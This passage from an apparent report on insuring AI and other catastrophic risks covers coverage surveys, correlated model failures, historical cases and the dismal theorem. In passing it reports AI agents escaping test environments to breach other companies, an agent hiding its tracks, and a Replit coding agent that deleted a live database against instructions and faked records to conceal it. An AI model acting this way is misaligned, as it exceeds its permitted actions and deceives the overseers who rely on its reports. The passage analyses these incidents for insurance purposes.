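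They found a public position on 461 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these, left it unclear in 28% and excluded it in 20%. The authors sorted the threats into four tiers:

1. Insurers expressly cover some threats, including false output, copyright infringement and a decline in a model's accuracy.
2. Older policies leave others unclear, such as losses from employees who use AI tools without permission.
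3. Some insurers actively exclude threats that others cover.
4. Three problems fall outside ordinary private insurance: software designs that make data theft easy, companies that lie about their use of AI, and the failure of a model that many companies share.

Berkley's exclusion for directors' and professional liability applied to 39 of the 55 threats. The ISO forms were counted as excluding only three, because the researchers included only threats that the published wording clearly captures. The forms would exclude many more if courts read "arising out of" broadly. Leung and colleagues call the 53% figure an upper limit, because they recorded a threat as covered when an insurer's advertising said so. This measures public claims, not what an insurer would pay. They declare no financial interest in the insurers they studied.

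Sellers do not seem to concentrate on the most common losses. A companion paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly recorded AI incidents. Seven products covered a decline in a model's accuracy, which caused none of those incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records may miss many cases of declining accuracy, since these rarely make the news. Sellers also have a reason to prefer failures that a contract can define and a test can measure.

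In RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and most lawsuits concerned intellectual property. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes what appears to be the same study, with 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that merely use AI, the typical customers of a business insurer, barely appeared in that data, so it is a poor basis for pricing their policies.

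RAND found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them, but most do not mention them. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) explains that the researchers identified this last group by elimination, so the study cannot distinguish insurers that decided to cover AI losses from those that never considered them. The filings also cover only the "admitted" market, where insurers hold a state licence. Several AI policies are sold in the more lightly regulated surplus-lines market, so the study probably understates how much specialist cover exists. RAND is a non-profit, though its researcher Romanosky also contributed to AIUC's report.

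Both surveys found that policies are often silent on AI, but they do not establish how insurable AI is. CSIS cites a 2025 Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI failed three of Berliner's nine criteria for insurability and strained five more, but Leung and colleagues judged that false output from a chatbot met all six of their condensed criteria. The results differ partly because the Geneva Association assessed generative AI as a whole, while Leung and colleagues assessed one type of error under a modest policy limit, which is much easier to insure. But Leung and colleagues also treat existing sales of cover as evidence that insurers can price it, which is a weak test when most of the products have been on the market for less than two years.

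Martin Eling, who co-wrote the earlier studies of cyber and microinsurance, made a similar distinction in a 2026 paper. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he thinks insurers can manage errors with clear causes and limited losses, but failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure. In the four databases he studied, recorded AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 30% to 62% a year. Eling warns that this growth partly reflects wider use of AI and better reporting, so insurers should not treat it as an estimate of their losses.

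### One model provider and thousands of claims

RAND identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance. Insurers focus particularly on the danger of thousands of customers depending on the same AI model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of companies' use of the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on.

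Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of about $400 million at a single company, but could not cope in the same way with a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses. He called this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Kalinich is one of the Aon employees who contributed to AIUC's report, but his point follows from how policies work. A policy limit caps the size of each customer's claim, but not the number of claims. If an insurer sold 10,000 companies cover of $1 million each, an error in an AI model they all used could cost it $10 billion, about 25 times the loss Kalinich thought insurers could absorb.

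The error could be a routine update that makes a model misread one kind of invoice, or a security flaw in a provider's servers. A regulator could also force a provider to withdraw a model that thousands of companies depend on. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* adds that companies using different models may still share cloud services and the software that runs their agents. An insurer cannot reduce this risk by selling in more countries or industries, because the same model may serve all of them.

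Leung and colleagues point out that a faulty AI model has no measure of severity like a hurricane's wind speed or an epidemic's death count. This makes it difficult to define the event that would trigger a catastrophe bond. An outage of several hours might cost almost nothing, while a subtle error that goes unnoticed for months could cost billions.

Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses from a model provider's failure. Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, advise them to exclude such failures for now. The case for this exclusion is strong, but it would leave many customers without cover just when they all needed it. The possibility of a shared failure also casts doubt on the first of Leung and colleagues' tiers, which treats false output as insurable because companies' losses are often independent.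 The losses are independent if each company used its chatbot badly, but not if the shared model caused every error.

So far this danger is mostly hypothetical, and insurers were able to manage the losses from the closest recent parallel, the CrowdStrike failure. Leung and colleagues say that it would count against their argument if a major failure by an AI provider caused widespread losses but little disruption to insurers.

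### The agent attacks of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. It is not publicly known who paid for the investigations and repairs, or whether any insurer received a claim.

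*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a British law firm that represents policyholders, examines which policies might pay in such a case. A victim's cyber policy typically covers unauthorised access, whoever or whatever gained it. Exclusions for attacks by states would not normally apply to a private company's agents, and few cyber insurers have adopted AI exclusions that would remove the cover. The victim is therefore fairly well covered, up to its policy limit.

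The company that ran the agents may find it harder to claim. Its cyber policy may cover damage to outsiders only if the attack counts as a "system failure", which is difficult to argue if the agents were working outside the company's own systems. Its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act, so a victim would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps to contain its agents. General liability insurance might cover claims from strangers, but this depends on unsettled law and on any AI exclusion in the policy.

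Insurers also refuse to pay for deliberate harm. An agent that steals a password and hides its tracks appears to act deliberately, although the company neither ordered nor expected the theft. Stewarts argues that courts should not treat the agent's conduct as the company's intention, because intent is a state of a human mind. No court seems to have decided the question for AI agents. An insurer could still examine what the company's staff knew and instructed, which would matter if managers had seen earlier agents escape and continued the tests without changing the safeguards.

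Even when a policy applies, the payment may depend on how many events the insurer counts, as it did after the attack on the World Trade Center. Suppose an operator's policy has a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit for each event, with no annual maximum. The operator's AI agents damage 20 companies, and each claims $3 million. The insurer pays $10 million if it counts one event and $40 million if it counts 20. But if the same $60 million of damage were spread across 200 companies at $300,000 each, and the insurer counted each attack separately, it would pay nothing because no claim would exceed the deductible.

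Shareholders may also sue executives. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes use a company's internal safety reports to deny cover to its directors. He thought this would strengthen leading AI companies' voluntary agreement on internal controls. This practice could also discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

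### What developers have told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, is the first detailed statement by a leading AI developer about its insurance. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer would cover, and potentially the capacity of the whole industry. It added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and could face large uninsured losses.

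Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since shareholders cannot easily claim that a company hid a risk it described. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a specialist in share offerings saying that long lists are common. The filing's statement is therefore weaker evidence about the insurance market than an insurer's refusal would be. Still, unlike companies that sell AI cover, Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this problem to investors.

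OpenAI filed its IPO paperwork confidentially in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). It does not appear to have published a version that allows a comparison.

CBS News reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, so it could pay for many losses itself. But that value depends mostly on future profits, and an accident large enough to exhaust its insurance could also destroy much of the value it would need to pay victims. This risk did not seem to deter investors, who had reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, according to Bloomberg Law.

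## What the five cases share and whether they bear Ewald out

All five risks fell short of Berliner's conditions for insurance, though not always on the same ones.

| Risk | Condition that failed | Who bore the loss | What insurers did | What the state did | Was the activity restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Largest possible loss, with few reactors to pool | Insurers at Three Mile Island; mostly TEPCO, other utilities and the state at Fukushima | Pooled a small amount of cover and excluded reactors from ordinary policies | Capped liability and guaranteed claims in the United States; lent money in Japan | Licensed everywhere, closed down in Germany |
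| Terrorism | Independence, and a probability that anyone could estimate | Insurers paid about two-fifths of the damage in 2001 | Excluded it, then sold it again with state support | Reinsured it | Hardly, beyond security rules |
| Pandemic closures | Independence | Mostly businesses and taxpayers | Refused most claims | Paid wages, lent money and cancelled many loans | Yes, by official order |
| Cyber attacks | Independence | Mostly the victims | Ended silent cover and excluded the worst state-backed attacks | Very little | No |
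| AI failures | Independence, where customers share a model | No catastrophic loss so far | Filed exclusions and sold small policies | No guarantee | No general restriction |

### Unpriced cover, shock, exclusion, public money

The cases share a rough sequence. Insurers cover a danger without charging for it, an event reveals how much that could cost them, they exclude the danger, and the state pays or promises to pay. In the United States, federal reinsurance for terrorism came 14 months after the September 11 attacks.

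The way insurers write policies helps explain how the sequence starts. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, describe how property insurers once covered only the causes of damage named in a contract, but over time moved to covering every cause the contract did not exclude. An insurer can therefore end up covering a danger it never thought of. Merck's "all risks" policies worked this way, as do many of the policies that may now unintentionally cover AI failures.

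Only terrorism followed the whole sequence in order. Insurers excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies and Congress guaranteed claims 22 years before Three Mile Island. American insurers began excluding viruses in 2006, after a small shock and long before the 2020 pandemic. Governments spent enormous sums in 2020, but no large economy built a permanent pandemic scheme. After NotPetya, insurers rewrote their policies, but governments left most cyber losses with the victims. Insurers are excluding AI before any AI catastrophe has happened.

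A shock also does not always drive insurers away for long. The modelling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) observed that reinsurers put new capital into hurricane and earthquake cover after the disasters of 1992 and 1994, but were reluctant to do the same for terrorism cover in the United States after 2001. Terrorism has a much shorter record than storms or earthquakes, so reinsurers had less reason to believe that higher prices would cover their losses.

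How hard a risk was to insure doesn't explain whether the state agreed to reinsure it. Losses from pandemic closures are less independent of one another than losses from terrorism, yet only terrorism got a permanent scheme. Utilities and property developers could tell Congress that they would not build without cover, whereas restaurants had no comparable threat. *The ‘Becoming’ Insurable of Terrorism Risk in the US* follows the arguments in Congress over whether terrorism insurance was indispensable. Insurance agents testified that hundreds of thousands of businesses depended on it for their future. Critics replied that the same people would call a public fund for natural catastrophes a bailout.

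### Known dangers and unconsidered ones

Trout draws a different lesson from four of these cases. He says that insurers competently price "known unknowns", dangers they recognise but cannot measure well, such as reactor meltdowns, large cyber attacks and the extra deaths in an epidemic. They fail ruinously on "unknown unknowns", which they had not considered at all, such as the 2001 attacks and the pandemic closures. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee these events either. If he is right, the most useful way to help insurers is to name new dangers early, and he does favour programmes that simply identify threats.

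It is hard to say which dangers insurers had failed to consider, though. According to Kunreuther and Pauly, insurers before 2001 thought causes such as terrorism too improbable to justify any change in premiums or reserves, so they knew of the danger but misjudged it. An underwriter listing known dangers in 2000 would surely have included terrorism, and one doing so in 2019 would have included epidemics, but ordinary property policies charged for neither. If we call a danger unconsidered whenever insurers failed to price it, Trout's claim becomes true by definition.

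Trout could answer that insurers had not considered the scale of the attacks or how a virus would reach their interruption policies. I think this is the best version of his claim, but it is much less reassuring. When a risk is heavy-tailed, the largest loss so far is a poor guide to the size of the next record, so even a well-known danger can cause a larger loss than any insurer priced for.

Limits and exclusions also hide the worst losses, as they have in cyber insurance. Suppose a cyber insurer collects $500 million a year and pays $250 million in ordinary claims. A nationwide attack would cost the economy $1 trillion, but the insurer's policies limit its own share to $200 million. Such an attack adds $0.2 million to the insurer's average annual claims if it comes once in 1,000 years, and $4 million if it comes once in 50. The long-run loss ratio is 50.0% in the first case and 50.8% in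 the second, so the insurer could misjudge the attack's frequency by a factor of 20 and hardly notice. The expected cost to the economy, however, rises from $1 billion a year to $20 billion.

The nine years without such an attack, from 2017 to 2025, also give an insurer almost no evidence about whether to expect one once in 50 years or once in 1,000. Nine years without one would be 83% likely at the first rate and 99% likely at the second.

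Trout accepts part of this, and notes that limits also protect nuclear insurers from truly catastrophic losses. Life insurers are his strongest example, because they generally pay for deaths in an epidemic like any others and so could not use exclusions to avoid COVID-19 claims. But that pandemic was only a moderate test, since it mostly killed older people. The record shows that insurers can price the part of a known danger they agree to cover, but it provides little evidence about the part they refuse.

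### Insurance after 2001

Soon after 11 September, Tom Baker considered whether the aftermath of the attacks supported Ewald's claim that precaution displaces insurance, in *Liability and Insurance After September 11th*. He and Jonathan Simon had argued that Western societies were moving from spreading risk to "embracing" it, on the theory that too much protection against loss produces too much loss, whereas Ewald described a movement towards avoiding risk altogether. Baker conceded that the attacks favoured Ewald's view, because the victims had made no relevant choices, nobody sensible embraces terrorism, and precaution was "the order of the day".

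Ewald still saw people being asked to embrace risk, and argued that the two reactions contradicted each other less than they seemed to. The federal terrorism insurance programme of 2002 illustrates this. The government was trying to prevent every attack, but it also left insurers with part of the losses so that they would still care about security.

Baker proposed addressing some of the insurance problems ahead by reviving the nineteenth-century assessment approach, in which members of an insurance association pay mainly after a loss, when they are billed for their share. American nuclear reactor owners already had such an arrangement, and the surcharge that follows a terrorist attack resembles it. Baker also wanted regulators to protect insurers from destructive competition, which can drive the price of insurance against rare disasters close to zero.

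Ericson and Doyle (2004) give stronger evidence that compensation persisted. In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, they studied how American insurers and the government responded to the attacks and found that the insurance system compensated the losses reasonably well, despite various problems. They also found that insurers and the government then rearranged the market so that terrorism cover could continue. They offered this as evidence against the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who had argued that modern societies live beyond the limits of insurability because nobody can calculate or compensate for dangers such as Chernobyl and mass terrorism.

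Insurers did this largely without statistics. Ericson and Doyle observed that a company may insure a risk despite scientific uncertainty if it thinks it can keep its loss ratio acceptable, and that each company defines a catastrophe by its own finances. *Uncertain Business*, their book on insurers of early death, disability, earthquakes and terrorism, reports that scientific data on these risks were absent, inadequate, contradictory or ignored.

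An underwriter can work this way because staying solvent requires knowing the size of a loss but not its probability. Suppose an insurer decides that it can afford to lose $200 million in one business district. It sells 20 policies there, each with a $10 million limit, and then stops selling. It charges 0.5% of the limit per year, or $1 million in total. Even if one bomb destroys every insured building, the company survives. Whether the price was fair depends on whether such a bomb goes off more or less often than once in 200 years, and the insurer may have no idea.

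Baker (2013), in *The shifting terrain of risk and uncertainty on the liability insurance field*, thinks such bets are normal. He argues that insurers very often cannot calculate a risk reliably except in hindsight, and that competition for premiums pushes them to cover such risks anyway. According to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, he opposes the received wisdom that insurance works well when the probability of loss can be determined and badly or not at all when it can't. Ewald's remark that the limit of risk is uncertainty belongs to that tradition.

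Baker, in *Uncertainty > Risk*, supports his view with the "runoff" market, where companies manage old policies that insurers no longer sell. Many of these policies cover asbestos or pollution claims that underwriters never imagined when they set the premiums. He concludes that insurers have so many ways to manage uncertainty that they will most likely continue to "muddle through". However, asbestos claims arrive over decades, which gives insurers time to raise money and negotiate settlements, so his evidence is less reassuring about a loss that falls due all at once.

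Muddling through can also harm customers. Ericson and Doyle warned that when insurers rely on judgement under uncertainty, they can make windfall profits as well as catastrophic losses, and can create shortages and new kinds of exclusion. O'Hare Airport's premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, so its insurers arguably added to the uncertainty it faced.

### Precaution and pre-emption in the war on terror

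Governments did turn to precaution after 2001, but mostly against suspected attackers. Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, identify four ideas behind this policy: no level of risk is acceptable, officials should plan for the worst case, the damage would be serious and irreversible, and the suspect carries the burden of proof.

Under a policy of precaution, officials restrict people on suspicion. Britain held foreign terrorism suspects without trial in Belmarsh prison. According to a press report that Aradau and van Munster cite, the evidence against them included a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. The suspects in effect had to prove that they were harmless. An insurer would have grouped people by their past claims, but these officials had to judge individuals whose future conduct no statistics could predict. Britain's highest court ruled in December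 2004 that the detentions breached human rights law, so precaution did not entirely replace the older demand for proof.

Pre-emption goes further, because the government uses force against a suspected threat before it materialises. Arnoldussen's *Precautionary Logic and a Policy of Moderation* describes how the criminologist Richard Ericson applied Ewald's ideas to the invasion of Iraq, which American officials justified partly by warning that proof might come in the form of a nuclear explosion. In 2004 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, defended his decision to join the invasion by saying that intelligence was not hard fact. He asked, as Ewald's decision-maker could have, whether people would prefer him to act and be wrong, or not to act and hope for the best.

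Inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons that officials had feared, and the war killed very many people. In *Precaution against Terrorism*, Stern applies Sunstein's objection to this setting, arguing that action based only on worst-case thinking can create new dangers and costs. She proposes that officials assess the risks a measure creates along with those it reduces, and that governments set up a body to review security measures, like the bodies that already review health and environmental rules.

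None of this ended terrorism insurance. Aradau and van Munster say that precaution has not ended insurance, and that governments added precaution to existing methods when those proved insufficient. They also describe insurers passing catastrophe risks to investors in the capital markets. This mattered more for storms than for terrorism, since RMS noted that nobody had yet issued a catastrophe bond for terrorism in the United States.

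### Preparedness and imagined disasters

Ewald's scheme leaves out preparedness, which means planning to withstand and respond to an event without estimating its probability. Preparedness neither compensates people nor forbids anything. Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, argues that it becomes especially prominent when a threat reaches the limits of insurance.

Collier and Lakoff (2015), in *Vital Systems Security*, trace one form of it to the early twentieth century, when planners recognised how much people depended on interlinked systems such as transport, electricity and water. Officials look for the points where a failure would spread and make them less vulnerable. For instance, a city might require its waterworks to keep a back-up generator. The generator is useful after a hurricane, a bomb or a cyber attack, so the city doesn't have to know which is most likely. But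 without probabilities it is hard to say how many generators are enough, or whether the money would save more lives in a hospital.

Officials also need some idea of what they are preparing for. In *Enacting catastrophe*, Collier (2008) describes a method he calls "enactment", which estimates the effects of an event that may never have happened. It doesn't rely on counting past cases, as a statistician does with house fires. His earliest example is American civil defence planning in the late 1940s for a nuclear attack. A planner can choose a bomb of a given size, place it on a map of a city, and work out from the buildings and population how many people would need hospital beds.

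Collier finds the same approach in the natural hazard models of the 1960s and 1970s, and in proposals to distribute federal security money according to terrorism risk. Insurers do much the same exercise as the civil defence planners when the U.S. Treasury asks them what an imagined attack on Newark would cost. Catastrophe models therefore help governments prepare for losses that insurers refuse, and also extend insurance into areas where claims records are thin.

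Collier argues that such estimates are a coherent form of knowledge and not merely subjective. The insurers' terrorism models support his claim for estimates of damage, but not for estimates of how often attacks will happen.

### Whether lockdowns were precaution

Lockdowns look like the clearest case of the state restricting ordinary activity because of an uncertain danger. In March 2020 officials knew that the virus had overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy, but they did not know what share of infected people would die or how much closing restaurants would help. The first closures were therefore partly precautionary in Ewald's sense. When England closed its restaurants again that November, officials had months of data, so the policy was closer to ordinary prevention.

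The claim that this precaution created an uninsured loss is only partly true. The closures imposed costs on businesses, but the phone-location study suggests that most restaurants would have emptied anyway because people were afraid, and most policies would not have paid for that loss either. But the official closure entitled British firms with prevention of access clauses to a payment.

What happened next fits Ewald's slogan badly. Insurers had refused to cover most of the loss, and the governments that had closed businesses then paid many of the wages. The same had happened on a smaller scale in 2001, when the American government closed the country's airspace and Congress gave airlines $5 billion within two weeks. Precaution led to more compensation in these cases, because a government that orders people to stop earning a living comes under strong pressure to support them.

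### Replacement, addition or state reinsurance

The five cases give almost no support to the idea that precaution replaces insurance. Germany comes closest. It decided to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima and closed its last reactors in 2023, but they had been insured until then. The decision came after Germany changed its mind about whether the danger was acceptable, not after insurance collapsed. In the United States, by contrast, private nuclear insurance was lacking, and Congress removed that obstacle so that companies could build reactors.

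The cases fit better with the view that governments add precaution to insurance. After 2001 they detained suspects and went to war while reinsuring buildings, and during the pandemic they closed businesses while paying them. This is closer to what Ewald wrote than to the slogan, since he expected the new paradigm to remain one of insurance. But he also expected doubt to change how societies assign responsibility, and the insurance record shows little sign of that. The disputes over Merck's computers and pandemic closures depended on the wording of contracts, not on what anyone should have suspected.

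The state took over as reinsurer in only two of the five cases, nuclear power and terrorism. The nuclear guarantee shows that a public backstop can shrink as an industry grows, but Congress has repeatedly postponed the end of the terrorism programme.

Where the state did not step in beforehand, it either paid in a hurry, as in the pandemic, or left victims to bear the loss, as it mostly has with cyber attacks. Theorists of precaution give the second outcome less attention. *The New Orleans effect*, an essay on climate change and the welfare state, predicts that citizens will increasingly ask governments to cover uninsurable risks and that governments will probably be unable to do so.

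These cases test Ewald's slogan more thoroughly than his argument. He was most concerned with harms that a whole society suffers once and cannot undo. After the reactor accidents, attacks, closures and malware, there was still a solvent state or an undamaged industry that could pay, even when nobody chose to.

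## Whether an AI catastrophe is uninsurable in principle

Whether anyone could pay for an AI disaster depends mainly on its size. Insurers could plausibly pay for the losses if a faulty model cost its users $20 billion. Only governments could pay for an epidemic engineered with a model's help, which might cost trillions. Some experts fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay.

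### From $50 billion to extinction

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, puts the limit of private insurance at about $50 billion per catastrophe. Four of its 37 authors, including lead author Cristian Trout, work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. At least nine more work for insurers, brokers or risk modellers, including QBE, Generali, Aon and Moody's. Others come from universities and policy institutes, with one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Trout takes responsibility for every claim. The insurance companies would benefit if governments took on the largest losses, but they had no obvious reason to understate how much cover they could sell.

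Trout and colleagues expect insurers to offer limited cover for events like the CrowdStrike failure when losses are below $50 billion. They think losses in the low tens of billions would strain the market without exceeding its capacity. Hurricane Ian in 2022 supports their view, since Bradley puts its insured losses at more than $50 billion, about 7% of the capital that the world's reinsurers held in 2025.

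The premium also looks affordable. If a $50 billion AI loss happened once in 100 years, and investors wanted the same 8% return as in the earlier examples, the cover would cost about $4.5 billion a year. That is roughly 1% of the $400 billion a year that Trout and colleagues say technology companies are projected to spend on AI infrastructure. But the highest published limit is $50 million per policy, so an insurer would have to sell 1,000 of the largest policies to provide $50 billion of cover. AI losses of this size are therefore uninsurable only for now, because insurers have the money but don't yet trust any estimate of the risk enough to commit it.

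Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for losses above $50 billion, such as those from AI-assisted bioterrorism or AI systems that escape human control. They estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $20 trillion, two-thirds of a year's output. In principle, a rich government could borrow even that much. At an illustrative 4% interest rate, borrowing to cover a $1 trillion loss would cost American taxpayers $40 billion a year, about 0.1% of output, and a $20 trillion loss would cost them $800 billion a year, or 2.7%.

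However, an AI disaster could weaken a government's finances just as the claims arrived. Trout and colleagues report that companies linked to AI account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of American shares since ChatGPT's launch. If investors lost faith in those companies, tax revenue and the value of insurers' investments would both fall. In the report's worst case, a disaster that causes about $100 billion of direct damage reduces American output by several trillion dollars over five years. That is a much larger multiple than for the 2001 attacks, which by their account cost less than three times the direct loss in total.

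The victims might also live in a different country from the developer. Congress could compensate people in Kenya harmed by an American model, but nothing would oblige it to, and the Kenyan government could not borrow on the same terms as the United States. For losses of this size, then, a state can replace private insurers only if it is rich and willing to pay.

Extinction is uninsurable in principle, however well anyone can estimate the risk, because it would leave no insurer, no claimant and no court to enforce the contract. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure it. If governments collapsed worldwide but people survived, there would still be claimants. However, insurers' reserves consist largely of bonds and shares issued by governments and companies that would no longer exist, so a store of grain would be more useful to the survivors than a fully funded policy.

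### Which obstacles could shrink

For smaller losses, AI falls short of several criteria for insurability, but some of the obstacles could become less serious.

Claims records for AI go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that developers build an AI system, release it and learn from its use in about eight months, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. The short cycle also means that insurers can learn quickly about common errors. AIUC's analysis of public data from 2023 to 2025 found that recorded incidents doubled each year while use grew 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. It also found that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

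Insurers can keep up with common errors through fresh tests and short policies, but rare disasters are harder to track this way. If ten developers each ran one generation of systems for eight months, insurers would have less than seven years of combined experience before every system was obsolete. This obstacle will last as long as AI keeps changing so fast.

The risk that one error will affect thousands of customers depends partly on how providers release their models. Suppose the $10 billion error in the earlier example came from a faulty update. If the provider sends each update to 5% of customers first and spots the fault there, the insurer loses at most $500 million. Customers could also keep a rival model ready to switch to. These measures would reduce the correlation between customers' losses but not remove it, because some errors go unnoticed for months and rival models can share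 the same weakness.

A government could also cause a correlated loss by ordering a halt to an AI model's use. According to Trout and colleagues, wider release of the most capable models has already been barred or delayed, partly on national security grounds, and the American government seems to doubt their safeguards. Halting a model that businesses already relied on would be much more disruptive. If 10,000 companies each lost $100,000 a day, their losses would reach $50 billion in 50 days. Releasing updates in stages would not help, since the order would apply to everyone at once. Switching to a rival model would help only if the order didn't cover it. Insurers would have to predict officials' decisions, as with lockdowns, and the loss would occur even if the halt prevented a worse disaster.

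**Deliberate misuse.** In November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught hackers backed by the Chinese state using its Claude model against dozens of targets. Trout and colleagues write that the model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. They expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. Premiums can reward customers for being careful, but they give no such incentive to criminals who aren't customers. This obstacle is therefore permanent, though developers can limit the damage by restricting access to dangerous capabilities. It doesn't rule out insurance, since American insurers have sold terrorism cover for over two decades with a federal guarantee and without reliable estimates of how often attacks happen.

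**Unclear causation.** Leung and colleagues point out that a loss involving AI might result from the model's output, a malicious prompt, a compromised tool, a supplier's failure or an employee's decision to trust the system, and that each cause can fall under a different insurance policy. Good records would often establish the cause, so insurers could require an independent technical report before paying a large claim. The AI system must not be able to alter those records. A Replit coding agent, told to make no changes, deleted a live database and then faked about 4,000 records to hide what it had done. Better records can greatly reduce this obstacle, as can a law that makes one company responsible whatever the cause.

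Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible. Thousands of trading agents belonging to different firms might cause a crash together although each acted reasonably on its own, and no court would hold anyone liable. Trout and colleagues list such failures among the risks of the technology and mention proposals to share leftover liability across the industry. Victims could also insure their own losses, and that insurance would pay whether or not anyone was liable. Legislators could therefore solve most of this problem for losses that have a date and a price. But if people gradually came to depend on AI systems that nobody could correct, no one could date or price the loss, so there would be nothing to insure.

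### The dismal theorem

Another argument is that for some catastrophes, no expected loss can be calculated. The economist Weitzman called his version of this argument the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

1. An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. On a common assumption, cutting someone's consumption to a tenth makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable to them, and this value has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
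2. Nobody knows exactly how widely future outcomes could vary. Analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited record, so it may be larger than they think.
3. Allowing for this error makes extreme outcomes more likely. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, an analyst who has to estimate its width should use a distribution with a heavy tail.
4. Far enough into the tail, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of disaster falls.
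5. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, so society should give up almost anything now to be slightly better off in the worst case.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Suppose that the probability of a shock falls with the 20th power of its size, where a shock of size four cuts consumption to a 10,000th of its former level and a shock of size five cuts it to a 100,000th. The larger shock is about 87 times less likely, but an extra dollar after it is 100 times as valuable as after the smaller one. Each further tenfold fall in consumption adds more to the expected value of an extra dollar than the one before, so that value grows without limit.

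Nobody could live on a 10,000th of today's consumption, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends. He derived it from how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. This removes the infinity, but the answer now depends on a number that nobody can measure. In one of his examples, society values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption per person, so it should give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33% with a multiple of 100, which is closer to usual estimates of the value of one person's life, and 98% with a multiple of 10,000.

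Weitzman described his result as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle". He came close to Ewald's view that decision-makers must take the worst hypothesis into account, though he used standard economics to get there. He did not think the theorem should stop all progress, and wanted people to judge its relevance case by case.

### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus agreed that analysts should take extreme events seriously, but he found in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He set out his objections more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

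One objection is that the theorem's assumptions about preferences have absurd results. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Someone with these preferences would pay to remove any chance of impact, even one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

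He also argued that the tail might have an upper limit. Using 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice, he estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. A firm limit like this keeps the expected loss finite.

The theorem also requires a very heavy tail or people who are very averse to risk. Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found a tail index of about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for the very worst. With an index of 3, the theorem holds only if people have a risk aversion of at least 4, which he thought was higher than normally observed. Weitzman's own examples use a risk aversion of 2. But these tail estimates come from disasters in single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, so they are weak evidence about a collapse that affects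 every country at once.

The theorem also doesn't account for what policies can achieve. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, the harm they would cause should not affect what governments do.

Weitzman had anticipated the argument that the tail has a limit. Cutting it off replaces infinity with a finite number, but that number may still be enormous and depend on where the cut is made. Anthoff and Tol (2021) examined estimates of the damage from carbon emissions and found that two of three climate models did not support Weitzman's dismal theorem, while the third did if people gave enough weight to the distant future. *Testing the dismal theorem*, another version of the study, found qualified support in previously published estimates.

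### From climate to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying, although he admitted that this judgment might be little more than intuition.

AI now does worse on his test for comparing dangers than genetically modified crops and asteroids, the two he examined in detail. He worried less about the crops because evolution had already tried countless combinations of genes, and less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. AI has no comparable record, and nobody has found a physical limit like the one Nordhaus inferred from the ice.

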